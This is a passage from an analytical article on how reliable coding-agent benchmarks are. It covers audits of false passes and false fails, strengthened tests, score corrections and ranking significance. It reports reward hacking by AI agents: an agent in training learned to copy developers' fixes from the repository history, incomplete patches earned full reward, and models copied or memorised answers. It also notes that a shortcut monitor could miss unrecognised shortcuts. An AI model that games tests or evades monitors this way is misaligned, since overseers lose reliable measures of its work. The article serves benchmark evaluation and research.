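| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Internal Qwen-Turbo | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Comparison | Audited and original tasks | Filtered and unfiltered tasks | Accepted and mostly rejected tasks | New and old tests on the same tasks |
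| Tasks per set | 512 | – | 7,500 | 4,889 |
| Runs per set | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 2.4 and 2.7 points better | Better on two benchmarks, similar on a third | Better at all five points compared | 59.1% at step 200, against at most 55.5% by step 350 |

For *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team had an AI agent rate whole tasks by exploring the repository and judging whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Against human labels, the agent's best version scored 91% on clarity and 81% on matching, using a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, which supports Zhang and colleagues' finding on a separate collection.

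Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The paper presents these gains only as curves and doesn't give the number of training runs. A rating of a whole task also doesn't identify the assertion at fault, so other researchers can't check the verdicts as easily as they could check a witness patch.

*Arctic-SWE* (October 2026) is closer in method to the SWE-Gym audit. An AI judge examined 17,861 tasks from three other collections. It wrote wrong patches and unusual but correct ones, then ran the tests on them. A plausible wrong patch earned the full reward on 30.0% of the tasks, and the judge found the tests too restrictive on 17.6%.

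In the task-selection experiment, a model trained on 7,500 accepted tasks outperformed one trained on 7,500 others, almost all of which the judge had rejected. A developer who skipped the audit would have a mixture of good and bad tasks, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of selection. Zhang and colleagues' original set, in which 28% of the tasks were faulty, better represents ordinary training data.

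The stronger-tests experiment is better controlled than either selection experiment, because both versions of the model trained on the same tasks and only the tests differed. The lead of at least 3.6 points comes from one run of each version. Chance could explain it but is not the most likely explanation, because repeats of the same setup in the team's other experiments differed by up to about 2 points.

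The model trained with the old tests also got full marks on more of its training tasks, 40.9% compared with 29.0%. This gap reflects both false successes and differences in what the two models had learned, because they wrote different patches. The paper's appendix includes this caveat, but its main text presents the gap as an estimate of how much of the first model's success was false. Zhang and colleagues avoided mixing the two by running old and new tests on the same patches.

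### Why stronger tests may have helped in one study only

The two hardening experiments differ most in how many wrong patches they could stop, and what kinds. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 28% of their tasks, and those tests catch only regressions. For each of the 4,889 tasks in the *Arctic-SWE* experiment, the judge had found a wrong patch that passed the tests, and an AI agent then strengthened those tests.

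Many of those wrong patches were incomplete fixes, which the SWE-Gym rule can't detect. In one task from Pillow, an image library, inverting a black-and-white image raised an error. The test called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward. In another task, a tool called doccmd needed to accept folders of documents. A patch that recognised only the two file types in the issue's example passed, although users can configure others. The new tests include a custom file type and reject that patch.

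An agent could fix only the reported example in almost any task, so the old tests may have reinforced this habit throughout training. Better tests would train the agent to write more complete fixes, some of which would pass benchmark tests that its partial fixes had failed. That would explain a higher solve rate even though the benchmark can't count false passes.

This explanation is untested, and the strengthened tests were not checked thoroughly. The team initially required them only to accept the gold patch and reject the original code. It later added a check that new tests reject a specific shortcut, but ran it on only 20 tasks. Some of the new tests may therefore accept the wrong patches they were meant to catch, and others may reject correct ones.

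Both papers show that agents quickly learn a habit that is rewarded on many tasks. In one *Arctic-SWE* run, the agent's container included each project's later history, where the agent could find the developers' fix. The agent learned to look up answers instead of working them out, and the share of attempts that looked beyond the current version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

The Qwen team penalised this and similar shortcuts during training. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed while using a recognised shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitor to apply the penalties and to measure the result, so an attempt that passed by using a shortcut the monitor didn't recognise would have counted as passing without one.

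## What the audits imply for reported solve rates

Estimates of the false-pass share, the fraction of passing patches that are wrong, range from about 1% to more than 40%. The main audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Sample and agents | How it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 patches, SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Reading beside the gold patch | 31% of passing patches (25% on a second count) |
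| UTBoost | 45 agents on Verified | Generated tests, checked by two people | Gaps in 5% of tasks |
| PatchDiff | 877 patches, three agents on Verified | Generated tests, 77 patches judged by hand | 11% of passing patches |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 patches, 30 agents on Verified | Tests against plausible wrong fixes | 20% of passing patches |
| Yao and colleagues, Verified | 805 patches, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests of the task's requirements | 7.6% of passing patches |
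| Yao and colleagues, Pro | 751 patches, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 29% of passing patches |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepSWE | 2,848 patches, several leading models | Same | 43.5% of passing patches |
| SWE-Gym audit | 1,854 patches, Qwen3.5-9B | Two AI models and a confirming script | 26% of distinct passing patches |
| MBPP experiment | Short programs, Qwen2.5-Coder | Added tests, then written rules | About 7% of rewarded programs |
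| METR | 265 patches, five models on Verified | Maintainers' reviews | About 60% of passing patches not mergeable (42% adjusted) |
| Datacurve | About 900 runs on 30 Pro tasks | An AI judge | False passes 8.5% of runs, false fails 24% |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably | Software engineers | 59% of those tasks faulty |
| OpenAI, Pro | 731 tasks | AI agents and engineers | 27% to 34% of tasks broken |

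METR's figure includes rejections for style, and the UTBoost and OpenAI figures count tasks, so those four rows don't estimate the false-pass share.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The choice of tests makes the largest difference to reported solve rates. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's added tests rejected 105 and SWE-ABS's rejected 2,184, about 21 times as many. SWE-ABS rejected more partly because its tests caught more faults and partly because it used a stricter definition of a fault.

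The definition of a fault can matter a lot even when everyone agrees on how a patch behaves. PatchDiff's 11% would become 31% if every patch its reviewers couldn't decide on were wrong. For example, in a DeepSWE task for Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces, the agent has to add a flag that records whether a scrolling log is following its newest entry. The prompt doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution makes it false, but all 30 passing patches that Yao and colleagues audited make it true for an empty log.

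If the reference solution defines correctness, all 30 are false passes. Yao and colleagues rejected none of them on this point, because they excuse a patch from an unstated requirement when more than half of the models with passing patches don't meet it. This rule is a reasonable safeguard against vague prompts, but they acknowledge that it also excuses an obvious mistake if most models make it.

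The share of patches an audit rejects also depends on the benchmark. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same agent program on Verified and Pro and audited its patches the same way, but the share they rejected was almost four times as high on Pro.

Differences between agents seem to matter less, at least among strong ones. The SWE-ABS tests rejected between 14% and 26% of the passing patches from each of the 30 leading agents. The choice of denominator can change a figure by more than the agents differ. The same SWE-ABS results can be reported as 50.2% of tasks, 19.78% of passing patches, or a 14.56-point drop in the average solve rate.

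### Working back from a reported score

Solving the solve-rate identity for *c*, the share of tasks with a correct patch, gives the following, where *a* is again the false-pass rate (among wrong patches) and *b* the false-fail rate (among correct ones):

c = (solve rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

R&D World (2026) lists SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder instead reports the 80.3% score for Claude Fable 5, which has the same base model and scores 80.0% in R&D World's table. Nobody has published *a* and *b* for either model, so the values below are only illustrations. The 40% value is close to the rate SWE-ABS implied for Claude 4.5 Opus on Verified.

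| Assumed error rates | Mythos 5, reported 80.3% | GPT-5.5, reported 58.6% |
|---|---|---|
| a = 5%, b = 2% | 81.0% | 57.6% |
| a = 5%, b = 15% | 94.1% | 67.0% |
| a = 40%, b = 2% | 69.5% | 32.1% |
| a = 40%, b = 15% | 89.6% | 41.3% |

With the rates in the last row, the reported score is 9 points too low for Mythos 5 and 17 points too high for GPT-5.5. The two kinds of error cancel when c = a/(a + b), which is 73% here. The reported score is too high for agents that are correct less often than that and too low for agents that are correct more often.

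A high score also limits the false-fail rate *b*. As long as correct patches are more likely to pass than wrong ones, no agent can score above 1 − *b*, so *b* can't exceed 19.7% for Mythos 5 on Pro. Datacurve's audit would imply a rate of 37% if half of its runs passed, and that figure can't apply to Mythos 5.

For strong agents, *b* is the more important rate to measure. When an agent is correct 80% of the time, changing *b* by one point moves the estimate four times as far as changing *a* by one point, because the agent produces four times as many correct patches as incorrect ones. Yet most of the audits looked for false passes.

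The formula is exact if *a* and *b* are the agent's own rates on the benchmark's tasks. In practice, anyone using it has to take these rates from another agent or a sample of tasks, which assumes that they are the same across agents and tasks. They probably vary, because only some tasks have overly specific tests, and models that have memorized the developers' choices pass those tests more often.

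The division magnifies sampling error as well. On 731 tasks, a score of 80.3% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With the rates in the last row, the margin on the corrected figure is more than 6 points, even if those rates are exactly right.

An audit of passing patches doesn't need *a*, because the false passes can be subtracted directly. Yao and colleagues do this for GPT-5.6 Sol on Pro, which lowers its solve rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. But they assume that the official tests check only what the task requires, so they add nothing back for false fails. If 24% of the runs were false fails, as in Datacurve's sample, the true rate would be 60.4%, above the reported score. Datacurve used other models and only 30 tasks, so 60.4% isn't a good estimate either, and the two audits together don't show whether the reported score is too high or too low.

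### Do the rankings survive?

If two agents have the same *a* and *b*, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). Grading errors then shrink the gap but leave the agents in the right order, as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. In the last row of the table above, a true gap of 48 points appears as 22.

All 30 agents changed rank in the SWE-ABS results, and Yu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. This suggests that errors fall unequally, though close scores reorder easily. UTBoost's tests lowered the same agents' scores by only 0.7 points on average, and 24 of the 30 still changed rank, with a correlation of 0.98.

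The false-pass rates are a better guide. If the strengthened tests are right about every patch, the published scores imply false-pass rates of 27% for OpenHands with GPT-5 and 44% for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code. This difference cuts TRAE's lead from 7 points to 1.

However, those are the two extremes among 30 agents, and each agent has only about 200 wrong patches. If every wrong patch independently had the same 36% chance of passing, luck alone would give the 30 rates a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, compared with the actual 3.7. Different agents' patches for the same task often pass or fail together, which reduces the spread that luck would produce, so some of the differences are probably real. Still, the reshuffling is weaker evidence of unequal errors than it looks.

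*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined whether the original rankings were meaningful. It compared agents using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If two agents are equally good, those tasks should split about evenly between them. Neighbours in the top 30 on Verified typically disagree on 61 tasks, but their total numbers of solved tasks differ by one. With 61 disagreements, an agent needs to lead by about 16 tasks, or 3 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

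None of the 29 neighbouring pairs met that standard. Of all 435 pairs in the top 30, 194 met it, and 41 still did after a correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data support two or three broad groups instead of 30 ranks. Each submission was a single run, so variation between runs adds further uncertainty.

Only one of the 435 pairs in the SWE-ABS scores reversed under the same 3-point margin, with an agent leading by at least 3 points before and trailing by at least 3 after. TRAE's June 2025 version went from 3.4 points ahead of OpenHands with GPT-5 to 3.2 points behind. The margin is rough because it depends on how often the two agents in a pair disagree, but most of the reported rank changes are evidently between agents that the benchmark could not separate anyway.

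Removing the tasks that every leading agent solves would not help separate neighbouring agents in the ranking. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the spread of the top 30 grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but no neighbours became separable, because the statistical test already excludes tasks on which both agents get the same result. They estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

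Large gaps are much more reliable. On the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs could be distinguished. Even then, the comparison is between combinations of a model and an agent program. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's score typically varied by 15.6 points across the agent programs submitted with it.

### What the laboratories report

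Anthropic's system cards for its mid-2026 models include both benchmarks. R&D World lists Verified scores of 95.5% for Mythos 5, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. It lists no Verified score for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 after it had stopped reporting that benchmark.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose some problems alongside their scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic reported in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorisation checks flagged some tasks. Neither note gives an error rate for the tests. OpenAI has published separate audits of both benchmarks but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate a score without the broken tasks.

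Companies have also used different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although Anthropic used all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems. Leaving out those 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points and probably changes it much less, but even one point is more than the gap between many adjacent leaderboard entries.

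Some launch scores come from benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench.

### Keep, replace or repair the benchmarks

The case for keeping the existing benchmarks is that large score differences are still informative. The four Anthropic models in R&D World's table rank in the same order on Verified and Pro. Fable 5 also beats Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode, which grades patches more strictly, although The Decoder reports scores of only 29.3% and 13.4%. METR's maintainers accepted far fewer patches than passed the tests, but merge rates and solve rates rose at about the same relative pace.

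Brand and Denain took a similar position in Epoch AI's June 2025 review. They read 40 of the 85 Verified tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They argued that near-perfect scores would still be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. They also warned that scores might be too high, because a passing patch can introduce a bug that the tests miss.

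OpenAI's later audit showed that this estimate was too low, but the argument about high scores mostly holds. If 7.6% of Mythos 5's passing patches on Verified were wrong, as Yao and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model would still have fixed at least 88% of the problems. With the SWE-ABS figure of 19.78%, it would have fixed at least 77%. Neither calculation excludes fixes the model remembered.

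OpenAI would replace benchmarks built from pull requests with purpose-written ones, because pull-request tests were never meant to judge every possible solution. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder.

Purpose-written tests can avoid many false fails, but they don't necessarily catch more wrong patches. Yao and colleagues' audit found its two highest rejection rates on benchmarks with such tests, 43.5% on DeepSWE and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the second rate comes from only 28 patches on two tasks. Both benchmarks also have long tasks with many requirements, so the high rates don't show that purpose-written tests are worse. New prompts can be vague too. Yao and colleagues classed at least one requirement as ambiguous in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

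Repairing a benchmark can raise or lower scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for unclear instructions, faulty environments and unsound tests in 168 benchmarks. Dropping the tasks it flagged raised average performance on Verified by 9.9%, whereas strengthening the tests with SWE-ABS lowered it by 14.56 points. Removing unfair tasks without strengthening the remaining tests may therefore make scores less accurate, even though they look cleaner.

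The auditing agent also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. Only 58% of its findings matched a fix, although some of the others were real problems that the maintainers had not addressed.

Strengthened tests can be applied equally to every agent, which is an advantage. Creating them for all 500 Verified tasks cost Yu and colleagues about $1,250. Yao and colleagues argue that no fixed set of tests can cover all the ways future agents will fail. On three other benchmarks, the SWE-ABS tests caught only 9.9% of the patches that Yao and colleagues' audit rejected. But that audit must be run separately on each new patch, at a cost of about $9 per patch, as implied by their figures. For a public leaderboard, a shared set of tests with occasional audits of new agents seems more practical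 than either method alone.

### An audit trail for every score

In an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which details the tests require but the tasks don't state, the precautions against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score on that part. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

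This would help readers account for the unfair tests and leaked answers that OpenAI found. It would help less with false passes, because a list of hidden requirements doesn't show what the tests fail to check, and a "cleaner" subset may have been screened only for unfairness. Publishing the patches and the result for each task as well would be more useful. The SWE-bench maintainers already do this for leaderboard submissions, which let Yu and colleagues regrade 11,041 patches and Liu and colleagues compare agents task by task. With the patches behind a launch score, an outside reviewer could judge a random sample of passes and failures and estimate both error rates for that model.
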